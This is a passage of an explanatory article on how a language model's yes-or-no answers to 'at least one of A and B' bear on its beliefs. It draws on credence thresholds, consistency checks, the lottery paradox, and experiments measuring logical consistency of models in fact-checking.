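# What a language model's answers to "is at least one of these true?" show about its beliefs

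## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. It produces an answer by picking these pieces one after another. People often treat a model's answers as a report of what it believes, and researchers have looked for ways to test whether they should. One way is to ask several questions whose answers constrain each other and check whether the answers are consistent. Questions about whether at least one of two claims is true are among the simplest of this kind.

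Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain in Lisbon on the first of March next year (claim A), and the model answers no. In a fresh conversation, the person asks whether it will rain in Oslo that day (claim B), and the model again answers no. In a third conversation, the person asks whether at least one of A and B is true, and the model answers yes. Do these three answers contradict each other?

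The verdict depends on what the two "no" answers mean, and explaining that precisely requires some terms from logic and the philosophy of belief.

### Propositions and the word "or"

A proposition is a claim that is either true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006). This matters in testing because a researcher can only give a model sentences, and the model may answer two wordings of the same proposition differently.

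Philosophers often represent a proposition as a set of possible worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Formal Representations of Belief* explains, a world can specify only the features that matter in the context. The rain case has four worlds: rain in both cities, in Lisbon only, in Oslo only, and in neither. Proposition A is the set of the two worlds with rain in Lisbon. A set of propositions is consistent if all of them are true in at least one world. Similarly, a set of yes-or-no answers is logically consistent if all of them could be correct together.

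The claim "A or B" is a disjunction, and A and B are its disjuncts. "Or" has two readings, which differ in a single row:

| Rain in Lisbon (A) | Rain in Oslo (B) | Inclusive "A or B" | Exclusive "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | false |
| yes | no | true | true |
| no | yes | true | true |
| no | no | false | false |

Classical logic and the consistency tests for language models both use the inclusive reading. In everyday English, though, people who hear "Mary is patriotic or quixotic", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disjunction* (2016), normally conclude that at least one of the descriptions fits, that not both do, and that the speaker doesn't know which. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that only the first conclusion is part of the sentence's meaning. Hearers add the other two because they assume that a cooperative speaker who knew more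 would have said more. A speaker can cancel either of these without contradiction. "Mary invited John or Bill or both" cancels the conclusion that not both are true. Someone who tells the players in a treasure hunt that the prize is in the attic or the garden can cancel the other by adding that they know which because they hid it.

The "or" in "Is it true that A or B?" may therefore be read as exclusive. The opening case uses "at least one of" because that phrase makes the exclusive reading much less likely.

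### An answer, a probability and a belief

Answers, probabilities and beliefs are easily confused. An answer is the word the model produces, "yes" or "no". A probability is a number that a researcher obtains alongside the answer or instead of it. A belief, in the philosophers' sense, is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Anyone can record a model's answers and probabilities, but people disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. Even if they do, a researcher still has to show that a given answer expresses one.

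Belief can be all-or-nothing or graded. In the all-or-nothing form, a person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it (believe its negation), or suspend judgement. If a question permits only "yes" or "no", someone who has suspended judgement cannot say so and has to pick one of the two. The graded form is credence, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1.

The simplest way to connect the two forms is to say that a proposition is believed when the credence in it reaches some threshold *s*, where *s* is above one half and below 1. The philosopher Richard Foley named this the Lockean thesis, after remarks by John Locke. A threshold of 1 would make belief mean certainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Roorda with one objection to that. Someone may fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States and still sensibly refuse a bet that pays a dollar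 if he was and costs a million if he wasn't, but a credence of exactly 1 would commit them to taking it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the threshold is the same for every person and occasion or changes with the context. The answer is even less clear for a language model. If its yes-or-no answers depend on something like a credence, then something like a threshold separates the yeses from the noes. But engineers didn't necessarily choose that threshold, and it might well change from one question to the next.

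Philosophers disagree about what it would take for a model to believe something, such as that it will rain in Lisbon. According to one family of views, dispositionalism, believing a proposition is just being disposed to behave as though it were true. The standard example is assenting to the proposition when asked, provided the person understands the language and wants to reveal their real opinion. We can't safely assume either condition for a language model. According to the rival family, representationalism, a believer has an internal representation of the proposition that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Representationalists would therefore treat a yes as at best evidence of a belief, and would also want to look inside the system.

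Research on language models has mostly used something close to the dispositional view. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues gave an early and explicit version in *BeliefBank* (2021), where they attached a memory of past answers to a question-answering model. They defined a system as appearing to believe a proposition if it produces answers consistent with that proposition and with its other beliefs. In practice, they expected a system that believes eagles are birds to give the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?", and to answer correctly about what follows, for instance that eagles lay eggs. A superseded draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), had started from the broader idea that a system believes a proposition if it acts as if the proposition were true, and had added that belief comes in degrees. The final version considered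 only answers, which made belief easy to measure but left out everything else a system might do.

Researchers have since used the word "belief" for different things. Kassner and colleagues stored each belief as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight for its strength, as in "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. The answer and the probability are both parts of the belief. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, reserve the term "revealed belief" for the probabilities a model computes over the next word, and contrast it with the "stated answer" that the model gives to a direct question. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, and leave open whether those responses correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. This usage is safer because researchers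 can run the experiments without settling that philosophical question first.

### How researchers obtain an answer

The opening case used separate conversations because a model computes its next word from all the preceding text, including its own earlier answers. If the three questions came in one conversation, the model could derive its third answer from the first two. Andrews and Sarkar put one question in each query by default and ran each query in a session with no access to the others. They chose this format to mimic ordinary use, in which different questions come from users who share no context.

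Once the question is in, there are three common readouts, that is, ways of taking an answer from the model.

One is the probability of the first answer word. Before the model produces any text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (the word or piece of a word it handles as a unit). If it gives 0.70 to "Yes", 0.20 to "No" and 0.10 to everything else, a researcher can discard the remainder and rescale, which makes the probability of yes 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. The calculation needs access to the model's raw output probabilities, which is why Mondal and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public. It also assumes that the first token determines the answer. They cite earlier work on multiple-choice questions which found that the answer indicated by the first token can differ from the one the model goes on to give.

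Another readout is a probability that the model writes as text when prompted. Andrews and Sarkar asked for a probability between 0 and 1, to four decimal places and in a fixed format, so that a program could collect it. This method works with any model that can follow the instruction, whether or not its weights are public.

The last is repeated sampling. Most models pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. If a researcher asks twenty times and gets fourteen yeses, the share of yeses is 0.7. When the model answers straight away, this share estimates the first-word probability, provided the sampling does not reshape the probabilities. When the model writes out its reasoning first, each run may take a different path, and the share measures how often the reasoning ends in a yes. Researchers also repeat questions that ask for a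 written number, since those numbers can vary too. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) give the example of an election forecast that comes out at 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on another, and they see no reason to reject a forecaster for that.

These readouts may measure different quantities. A person who thinks rain in Lisbon is 60 percent likely, and who answers yes whenever a claim is more likely than not, will say yes every time they are asked whether it will rain. The share of yeses is then 1, although the person's credence is 0.6. A model could likewise put a probability of 0.98 on the word "Yes" and write "0.6" when asked for a number without contradicting itself, because the first figure is about the next word and the second is about the weather. Mondal and colleagues report mismatches between completions and stated answers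 that are harder to reconcile, including some about the roll of a fair die.

### Checking answers without an answer key

A consistency check compares a model's answers to logically related questions with one another, so it needs no answer key. It can therefore be used on questions nobody can answer yet, such as whether it will rain in Lisbon next March.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) explain the general reasoning in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. When questions are related in a known way, their true answers must satisfy some rule, so if a model's answers break that rule, at least one of them is wrong. The paper's example is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving it. If it gives 40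 percent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check does not reveal which.

The method works even on systems whose answers no human could grade. Fluri and colleagues tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. The engine scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and in 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions, its score changed by more than 0.25 after the board was rotated or mirrored. A beginner can see that something is wrong in those cases without knowing the right score. Software engineers had long used this approach, called metamorphic testing, to check whether the outputs of several runs of a program are related as they should be.

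One violation in such a check proves there is an error somewhere, but a clean record proves very little, partly because it depends on which questions the researcher asked. Andrews and Sarkar make this point about probabilities. A set of probabilities is coherent if it fits at least one probability distribution or, equivalently, if there is no Dutch book against it, meaning no set of bets at those probabilities that wins whatever happens. Adding events to the set can expose incoherence that was already there but can never remove it.

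More importantly, answers can pass every coherence check and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent. The forecast is absurd, but it is coherent whatever events one asks about, because a probability distribution with all its weight on one outcome is still valid. A model that had memorised the real outcomes would get the same perfect score.

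Something similar can happen with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a second model answers no to rain in Lisbon, no to rain in Oslo, and no to rain in at least one of them. These answers are consistent. But if it then rains in Oslo and not in Lisbon, two of the three are wrong, whereas the model in the opening case, whose answers looked suspect, got only one wrong.

Consistency is how well a model's answers agree with each other, and accuracy is how well they agree with the facts. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) measures consistency by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question that have the same meaning, whether or not the answers are correct. In the experiments of *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021), one model was 100 percent consistent but too inaccurate to trust. The human volunteers in the same study were highly consistent, even on several tasks where they were less accurate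 than the models.

Consistency and accuracy are still related. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, though the relationship was strong on some checks and almost absent on others. They also tried adjusting a model's forecasts to agree with its forecasts on related questions. This improved consistency on the checks they had adjusted for, but not on other checks, and it did not make the forecasts more accurate.

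## What a yes to "A or B" implies about A and about B

Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and the weather in Lisbon and Oslo can turn out in four ways. The table shows how many of the three answers are right for each combination and outcome.

| Lisbon (A) | Oslo (B) | At least one | Right if rain in neither | Right if Lisbon only | Right if Oslo only | Right if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
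| yes | yes | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no | no | no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The rows with a 3 are logically consistent. The four rows without a 3 break the truth table for "or", so at least one answer in each is wrong whatever the weather. The opening case (no, no, yes) is one of these four.

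### Yes to a part and no to the whole

In three of the four inconsistent patterns, someone says yes to A, to B or to both, but no to "A or B". This is a mistake wherever the belief threshold lies. If it rains in Lisbon, it rains in at least one of the two cities, so a coherent person can't be more confident in A than in "A or B". If their credence in A is high enough for a yes, so is their credence in "A or B".

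The argument assumes that one threshold applies to all three questions, which may not be true of a language model. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.55 in A and 0.6 in "A or B", but needs a credence of 0.5 to say yes to the short question and 0.65 to say yes to the longer one. It would then say yes to A and no to "A or B". These answers contradict each other even though the credences are coherent, so the fault would lie in how the model turns credences into answers.

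The answers yes, yes, no could also be consistent with each other. If the model treated "or" as exclusive, they would be correct whenever it rains in both cities.

### No to both parts and yes to the whole

No, no, yes is also inconsistent, but the table shows that it does better than the other inconsistent patterns. It gets two answers right in every outcome except rain in both cities, when it gets one. No other pattern does at least as well in all four outcomes. Each pattern with a yes to a part and a no to the whole can be replaced by one that is never worse and sometimes better. For example, someone who switched from yes, no, no to no, no, yes would gain two right answers if it rained only in Oslo and lose nothing otherwise.

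A person with coherent credences can say no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B". Suppose their credence is 0.4 in rain in Lisbon, 0.4 in rain in Oslo and 0.7 in rain in at least one of them, and they say yes whenever a credence is at least 0.5. They will answer no, no, yes. Their credences are coherent because they fit a probability distribution that gives 0.1 to rain in both cities, 0.3 to Lisbon only, 0.3 to Oslo only and 0.3 to neither.

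With these probabilities, answering no, no, yes also gives the most right answers on average, at 1.9 out of three. The consistent pattern yes, no, yes averages 1.7, and no, no, no averages 1.5. But no, no, yes can't get all three right, whereas each of those two consistent patterns has a 30 percent chance of doing so. Whether the person should answer no, no, yes therefore depends on whether they want as many right answers as possible or a chance of getting all three right.

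The example also doesn't depend on a threshold of 0.5. Someone who is certain that it will rain in exactly one of the two cities, but has no idea which, has a credence of 0.5 in each part and 1 in the disjunction. At every threshold above 0.5, they will answer no to each part and yes to the disjunction. So if "no" means only that a credence is too low for a yes, no threshold rules out this pattern.

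### What a credence in the disjunction leaves open

There are still limits on how far a credence in a disjunction can rise above the credences in its parts. To derive them, let *p* be the probability of rain in both cities, *q* of rain in Lisbon only, *r* of rain in Oslo only, and *u* of rain in neither. These add up to 1, and

- P(A) = *p* + *q*
- P(B) = *p* + *r*
- P(A or B) = *p* + *q* + *r*

P(A or B) exceeds P(A) by *r* and exceeds P(B) by *q*. Neither *q* nor *r* can be negative, so P(A or B) is at least as large as the larger of the two. In the other direction, P(A) + P(B) counts the outcome with rain in both cities twice, so it exceeds P(A or B) by *p*. P(A or B) is therefore no larger than the sum, and like any probability it cannot exceed 1. Together:

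max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

The probability of the disjunction equals the lower limit when one part is true only if the other is, for example if it never rained in Oslo without also raining in Lisbon. It equals P(A) + P(B) when the parts can't both be true. If the credence in each part is 0.4, any credence in the disjunction from 0.4 to 0.8 is coherent. If rain in the two cities were independent, the credence in the disjunction would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.64. Paleka and colleagues use these bounds as one of their scored tests for forecasts.

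Suppose a researcher knows only that someone's credence in "A or B" is 0.7. By the same bounds, neither A nor B can have a credence above 0.7, and the two credences must add up to at least 0.7, so at least one of them must be 0.35 or more. Nothing else follows about the two credences, and all the distributions in the next table give "A or B" a credence of 0.7.

| Both | A only | B only | Neither | Credence in A | Credence in B | Credence in "A or B" after learning that A is false |
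|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

At a threshold of 0.5, everyone in this table would say yes to "A or B", but their answers about A and B separately would include every combination of yes and no, including no to both.

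The last column shows another difference between them. "A or B" together with "not A" implies B. But someone who accepted "A or B" only because they accepted A has no reason to conclude B when A turns out to be false. They should give up the disjunction instead, while someone who was confident in B all along can keep it. So two people can answer yes with the same credence for different reasons.

A yes-or-no answer gives even less information about A and B than a numerical credence does. If a model answers yes exactly when its credence is at least 0.5, its yes to "A or B" implies only that its credence in at least one of the two is 0.25 or more. With ten disjuncts, that minimum falls to 0.05.

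A confident no to "A or B" is far more informative than a yes. If a coherent person's credence in "A or B" is 0.05, their credence in each part is at most 0.05. For example, a coherent person who believes that it will rain in neither Lisbon nor Oslo must also believe that it won't rain in Lisbon and that it won't rain in Oslo.

To recover the whole distribution, a researcher needs three suitable numbers, since there are four outcomes and their probabilities add up to 1. Credences in A and in B provide two, and asking about "A and B" provides the last. That credence is *p*, and subtraction then gives *q*, *r* and *u*. The disjunction would do equally well as the last question because of an identity that Paleka and colleagues also list among their checks:

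P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B)

The answers on A, B and "A or B" therefore determine what the answer on "A and B" should be. In the rain example, it is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.7, or 0.1. Asking about "A and B" as well tests whether the model is coherent. But the answers on "A or B" and "A and B" alone don't reveal much about A and B separately. If those answers are 0.7 and 0.1, the chance of rain in exactly one city is 0.6, and a researcher can't tell how that 0.6 divides between Lisbon and Oslo.

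### When "no" means "I believe it is false"

So far, "no" has meant that the speaker isn't confident enough to say yes. It can also mean that the speaker believes the claim is false. Someone who suspends judgement can answer "no" in the first sense but not in the second. For example, a person with a credence of 0.4 that it's raining in Lisbon has a credence of 0.6 that it isn't. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.8, they believe neither.

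On the stronger meaning, the threshold does matter. Suppose someone believes a claim when their credence in it reaches *s*, and says no only when they believe the claim is false. Then:

1. They say no to A, so their credence in "not A" is at least *s*, and their credence in A is at most 1 − *s*. The same goes for B.
2. By the upper bound, their credence in "A or B" is at most 2(1 − *s*).
3. They say yes to "A or B", so their credence in it is at least *s*.
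4. Therefore *s* ≤ 2(1 − *s*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ 2/3.

A coherent person with a threshold above two thirds can't believe that A is false, that B is false, and that at least one of them is true. With *n* statements instead of two, a coherent person can hold all the corresponding beliefs only if the threshold *s* satisfies *s* ≤ *n*(1 − *s*), which means *s* ≤ *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Number of disjuncts | Highest threshold at which someone can disbelieve every disjunct and believe the disjunction |
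|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 0.999 |

These limits are exact. A limit is reached when there are *n* + 1 equally likely outcomes and each of the *n* disjuncts is true in exactly one of them, a different one each time, so that none is true in the remaining outcome. For two disjuncts, this is a fair lottery with three tickets, where A is "ticket 1 wins" and B is "ticket 2 wins". Tickets 1 and 2 each have a 2/3 probability of losing, and the probability that one of them wins is also 2/3.

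Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, uses the same three-ticket lottery to argue about reasoning that involves no numbers, only claims that are usually or probably true. Each of the first two tickets is unlikely to win, but it is likely that one of them will. He concludes that any logic for such reasoning must sometimes accept a disjunction without accepting either disjunct.

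A researcher can try to find out whether a language model's "no" reflects disbelief or suspended judgement by also asking about the negations. If the model says no to both "Will it rain in Lisbon?" and "Is it false that it will rain in Lisbon?", it may have something like suspended judgement. If it says yes to the negated question for both cities and yes to rain in at least one, its threshold is at most two thirds, its threshold varies between questions, or its credences are incoherent. Answers to the three original questions alone don't distinguish these cases from suspended judgement.

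### Two cases of belief in a disjunction without belief in a disjunct

In the rain example, the credence in the disjunction was only moderately high. People can also be certain of a disjunction, and have excellent reasons for it, without believing any of its parts.

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. A person who knows the rules is right to believe "ticket 1 will win, or ticket 2 will win, and so on up to ticket 1,000", but has no reason to believe that any particular ticket will win.

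Gheorghiu (2025), in *On the Logical Content of Logic Programs*, discusses this case while asking what we can say a logic program knows. A logic program is a collection of facts and rules that a computer searches to answer queries. On the simplest account, the program supports "A or B" exactly when it supports A or supports B. Gheorghiu calls this explicit disjunction and considers it too strong for knowledge, because someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery will win without knowing which one.

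Gheorghiu therefore defines an implicit disjunction. Roughly, a program supports it if every conclusion that would follow from A, and would also follow from B, already follows from the program. His example is a research group that has bought all the tickets and will spend the prize on an office party. What they buy may depend on which ticket wins, but they can already conclude that there will be supplies. He also proves that if a program supports the implicit disjunction and the negation of one part, it supports the other part. So believing the disjunction has consequences of its own, even for someone with no view about which part is true. Researchers who required every yes to a disjunction to come with a yes to one of its parts would be applying the explicit reading, and would mark a sensible person's answers about the lottery as wrong.

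The other case comes from mathematics, where the uncertainty about the parts has nothing to do with chance. A number is algebraic if it solves some polynomial equation with integer coefficients, as the square root of 2 solves x² − 2 = 0. Otherwise it is transcendental. Mathematicians have proved that e (about 2.718) and π are both transcendental, and they can also prove that at least one of e + π and eπ is. Yu (2026), in *Tail Criteria, No-Go Audits, and Apéry-Type Certificate Obstructions*, gives the short argument:

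1. Suppose that e + π and eπ were both algebraic.
2. The equation x² − (e + π)x + eπ = 0 would then have algebraic coefficients.
3. Its solutions are e and π, because the left side equals (x − e)(x − π). The solutions of an equation with algebraic coefficients are themselves algebraic, so e and π would be algebraic.
4. But e is transcendental, so e + π and eπ can't both be algebraic.

As Yu notes, the argument doesn't identify which of the two is transcendental. It refutes the assumption that both are algebraic, and it would work the same way whichever one was transcendental.

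Mathematicians can sometimes get from a result of this form to one of its parts by using an additional fact to rule out the other. Waldschmidt (2026), in *An introduction to the strategy of transcendence proofs*, presents the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, by which at least one of α and e^α is transcendental for any nonzero complex number α. If α is 1, then α is algebraic, so e must be transcendental. If α is iπ, then e^α is −1, which is algebraic, so iπ must be transcendental, and hence π as well. Nobody knows a fact that rules out either e + π or eπ in this way. Waldschmidt also describes the six exponentials theorem, by which at least one number in certain sets of six is transcendental.

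Apparently, nobody has yet settled whether e + π or eπ is transcendental. Yu reports that even the irrationality of e + π, a weaker claim, remains open. Both numbers would be transcendental if Schanuel's conjecture were true. The conjecture concerns a list of *m* complex numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others, extended by e raised to the power of each. According to the conjecture, at least *m* of the resulting 2*m* numbers satisfy no polynomial equation with integer coefficients among themselves. For the numbers 1 and iπ, the full list is 1, iπ, e and −1. Since 1 and −1 each satisfy such an equation on their own, iπ and e would have to be the independent pair. Then no polynomial equation with integer coefficients could link e and π, but there would be one if e + π or eπ were algebraic. However, *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (2026) describes Schanuel's conjecture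 as an open problem, and *Counting Bessel zeros and applications* (2026) has to assume it.

This may change quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that one of its models had produced. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, describes headline results that include one on how irrational π is but none on e + π or eπ. One of the other manuscripts could bear on either number. If the problem were solved, the example would still work, because the argument needs only the transcendence of e. Charles Hermite proved that in 1873, so for about 150 years mathematicians could justify the disjunction without being able to prove either part.

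This case differs from the lottery, where someone who knows the rules gives each ticket a tiny chance of winning. A mathematician who expects Schanuel's conjecture to be true will think that e + π and eπ are each very probably transcendental. On a simple threshold view, the mathematician believes both parts, and lacks those beliefs only if believing a mathematical claim requires something like a proof. A model asked whether e + π is transcendental might therefore say yes because that is likely, or no because nobody has proved it, and the two answers need not reflect any disagreement about the mathematics.

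If someone is certain that "A or B" is true, their credences in A and B must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be one half or more. Anyone who accepts the proof but believes that e + π is algebraic, and also believes that eπ is algebraic, therefore has incoherent credences if believing something requires a credence above one half.

### The lottery paradox

The lottery also creates a problem about belief in general. The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the best-known version in 1961. Take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and suppose it is rational to accept any claim with a probability above 0.99. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so it is rational to accept that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If it is also rational to accept "A and B" whenever one rationally accepts A and rationally accepts B, then combining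 the claims one at a time makes it rational to accept that every ticket will lose. This contradicts the claim that some ticket will win, which it is also rational to accept.

The lottery paradox is the "no, no, yes" pattern with 1,000 parts instead of two. Saying that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose is the same as denying that at least one of them will win. So a person who believes a disjunction but disbelieves every disjunct also believes several claims, the negations of the disjuncts, while disbelieving their conjunction.

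Each step in the reasoning adds only a thousandth to the chance of error, which is perhaps why no step looks like a mistake, but these small risks add up. The probability that none of the first nine tickets wins is 0.991, which is above the threshold. For the first ten it is exactly 0.99, which is not, and for all 1,000 it is zero.

The contradiction follows from three principles: high probability is enough for belief, rational beliefs are closed under conjunction, and it is irrational to accept claims one knows to be inconsistent with each other. The main replies reject or modify one of the first two.

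Kyburg himself responded by rejecting closure under conjunction. A person may believe of each ticket that it will lose and still refuse to conclude that they all will. Billington also rejects it, for reasoning without numbers. In his three-ticket lottery, it is plausible that ticket 1 loses and plausible that ticket 2 loses, but both lose only if ticket 3 wins, which is not plausible. He keeps a limited form of closure, in which combining an established fact with a plausible claim always gives a plausible claim.

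The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, provides some support for this reply. A writer who has carefully checked a book believes each statement in it, but also believes, from experience with earlier books, that at least one statement is wrong. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, the writer has a credence of 0.99 in each, and the errors are independent of one another. The probability of no errors is then 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. It seems just as reasonable for the writer to believe that the book contains a mistake as to believe each claim.

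One drawback of rejecting closure is that people may hold beliefs they know can't all be true. Deductive argument also becomes less useful, because believing each of twenty premises would no longer justify believing what follows from all twenty unless the combined risk of error is small enough. For someone who accepts these drawbacks, if a language model answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B", that isn't by itself a sign of irrationality, even when each no means "I believe it is false". One would have to look at the model's credences to tell whether it is irrational.

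Other philosophers reject the threshold view instead, and some of them want to do without all-or-nothing belief altogether. On their view, if the chance that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, the rational attitude is a credence of 0.999, and there is no further question about whether to accept that it will lose. The paradox then disappears, since nobody accepts the claims that generate it. But people still have to give yes-or-no answers, which on this view are only rounded credences. We shouldn't expect the rules that hold for the original numbers to hold for the rounded ones. For example, 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8, but rounding all three to the nearest whole number gives 0, 0 and 1.

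One can also keep all-or-nothing belief and deny that high probability is enough for it. Several such proposals, including one by John Pollock, rely on particular features of lotteries to explain why nobody should accept that a given ticket will lose. They do not obviously carry over to the preface paradox, where the author has checked each claim individually and nothing guarantees that one of them is false.

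The remaining reply is to raise the standard for belief, but no fixed threshold below 1 is high enough. For any threshold *s*, a fair lottery with at least 1/(1 − *s*) tickets brings the paradox back. That is 100 tickets for a threshold of 0.99 and a million for 0.999999. A threshold of exactly 1 avoids the contradiction, because the conjunction of two certainties is certain. But it implies that people believe very little, and it runs into Roorda's objection about Millard Fillmore and the million-dollar bet.

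A more moderate version lets the threshold rise with the number of claims under discussion. For questions about two cities, any threshold above two thirds is high enough. If the threshold is 0.7 and a person's credence in rain is 0.3 for each city, they believe that it won't rain in Lisbon and believe that it won't rain in Oslo. Their beliefs are consistent, because their credence that it will rain in at least one of the cities is at most 0.6, too low to count as belief. Their beliefs still might not be closed under conjunction, because their credence that both cities stay dry could be as low as 0.4.

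This version is awkward to apply to a language model. When a researcher asks each question in a separate conversation, the model has no information about how many related claims are being tested. A threshold that depends on those other claims couldn't adjust to them, so the separate answers could still be inconsistent.

Someone can believe "A or B" without believing A or believing B, even under the strictest standard, which counts only certainties as beliefs. For example, someone may be certain that it will rain in exactly one of Lisbon and Oslo but have no idea which. They believe that it will rain in Lisbon or Oslo, but they don't believe that it will rain in Lisbon or that it will rain in Oslo.

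## Experiments on yes-or-no answers

Uncertainty can explain why a model answers no to A and no to B while answering yes to "A or B", but it can't explain why a model answers yes to A and no to "A or B". Ideally, experiments would count these two patterns separately, but most published ones combine them in one score, and several don't separate disjunctions from other logical relations.

### A test with the facts in the prompt

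Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested disjunctions directly in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. They took facts from knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Thomas Mann | award winner | Nobel Prize in Literature". They made false facts by replacing the object with a wrong one. They also joined facts with "and" or "or". Each prompt listed related facts from the graph, cut to about 1,000 tokens, followed by a question about whether the fact or combination was correct. The models had to answer yes or no, and the researchers switched off random sampling.

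The main experiment used three small models with public weights: Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7 billion, and Gemma with 2 billion. Further tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

They define a model as consistent on "A or B" if it says yes to "A or B" exactly when it says yes to A, to B or to both. There are eight possible patterns of answers to the three questions, and the four that fit the truth table pass. A model fails, for example, if it says no to both A and B but yes to "A or B", or if it says yes to A but no to both B and "A or B".

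This demand is fair when the prompt lists the facts. Someone can check the list for A and for B, and if they find neither, they have no reason to accept "A or B". Ghosh and colleagues supplied the list because models might be inconsistent about facts they don't know. But the demand would be too strong for uncertain questions, such as those about the rain or the lottery.

The table gives the scores for disjunctions before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions with their correct answers. Freebase and NELL are two of the knowledge graphs.

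| Model and source of facts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Freebase | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 13B, NELL | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 7B, Freebase | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B, NELL | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2B, Freebase | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B, NELL | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

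Before fine-tuning, the accuracies are all close to what a model would get by saying yes to every disjunction. If the test pairs divide equally into both true, only A true, only B true and neither true, a model that always says yes is right 75 percent of the time on "A or B" and 25 percent of the time on "A and B". On the NELL facts, Llama 2 7B scored 75 percent and 26 percent.

A related test of one of De Morgan's laws, which makes "not (A or B)" equivalent to "not A and not B", shows this habit directly. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B accepted both sides whatever the facts were, so its consistency was 1.00 and its accuracy 0.25. A model that says yes to A, yes to B and yes to "A or B" likewise never breaks the rule for disjunctions, which may be why Gemma, the smallest of the three models, had the highest consistency. That a model can be consistent without being accurate also counts against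 the claim in the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) that people can verify the correctness of logically consistent models directly, without complicated benchmarks.

Llama 2 70B seems to have had the opposite tendency, to answer no. On Freebase, its accuracy was 0.32 for disjunctions and 0.91 for conjunctions, where always answering no would score 0.25 and 0.75. Its consistency on disjunctions was 0.62, lower than for any of the smaller models. GPT-4o did much better, with an accuracy of 0.97 and a consistency of 0.95 on about 1,000 disjunctions, but its accuracy fell to 0.76 on claims of the form "A or (B and C)".

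These scores don't show which inconsistent patterns the models produced. The prompts also joined the facts with a plain "or", so a model that treated "or" as exclusive could lose a mark for answering yes to each fact separately and no to the two joined together.

Another test avoids both problems. "A or B" and "B or A" express the same proposition on either reading of "or", so being unsure about the parts gives a model no reason to treat the two orders differently. Before fine-tuning, swapping the order changed Llama 2 13B's answer in 15 percent of the Freebase cases and 20 percent of the NELL cases. For Llama 2 70B, the figure was 6 percent on Freebase. These are clear failures, though they could come from sensitivity to wording rather than from conflicting beliefs.

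For single facts, a model counted as consistent if it gave opposite answers to a true fact and its altered version, for example that Vietnam's capital is Hanoi and that it is Sorkh Qaleh. These claims aren't negations of each other, because both would be false if the capital were a third place. Answering no to both is therefore wrong but not contradictory. The score depends on knowing that one of the claims is true, so it is closer to a measure of accuracy than of consistency.

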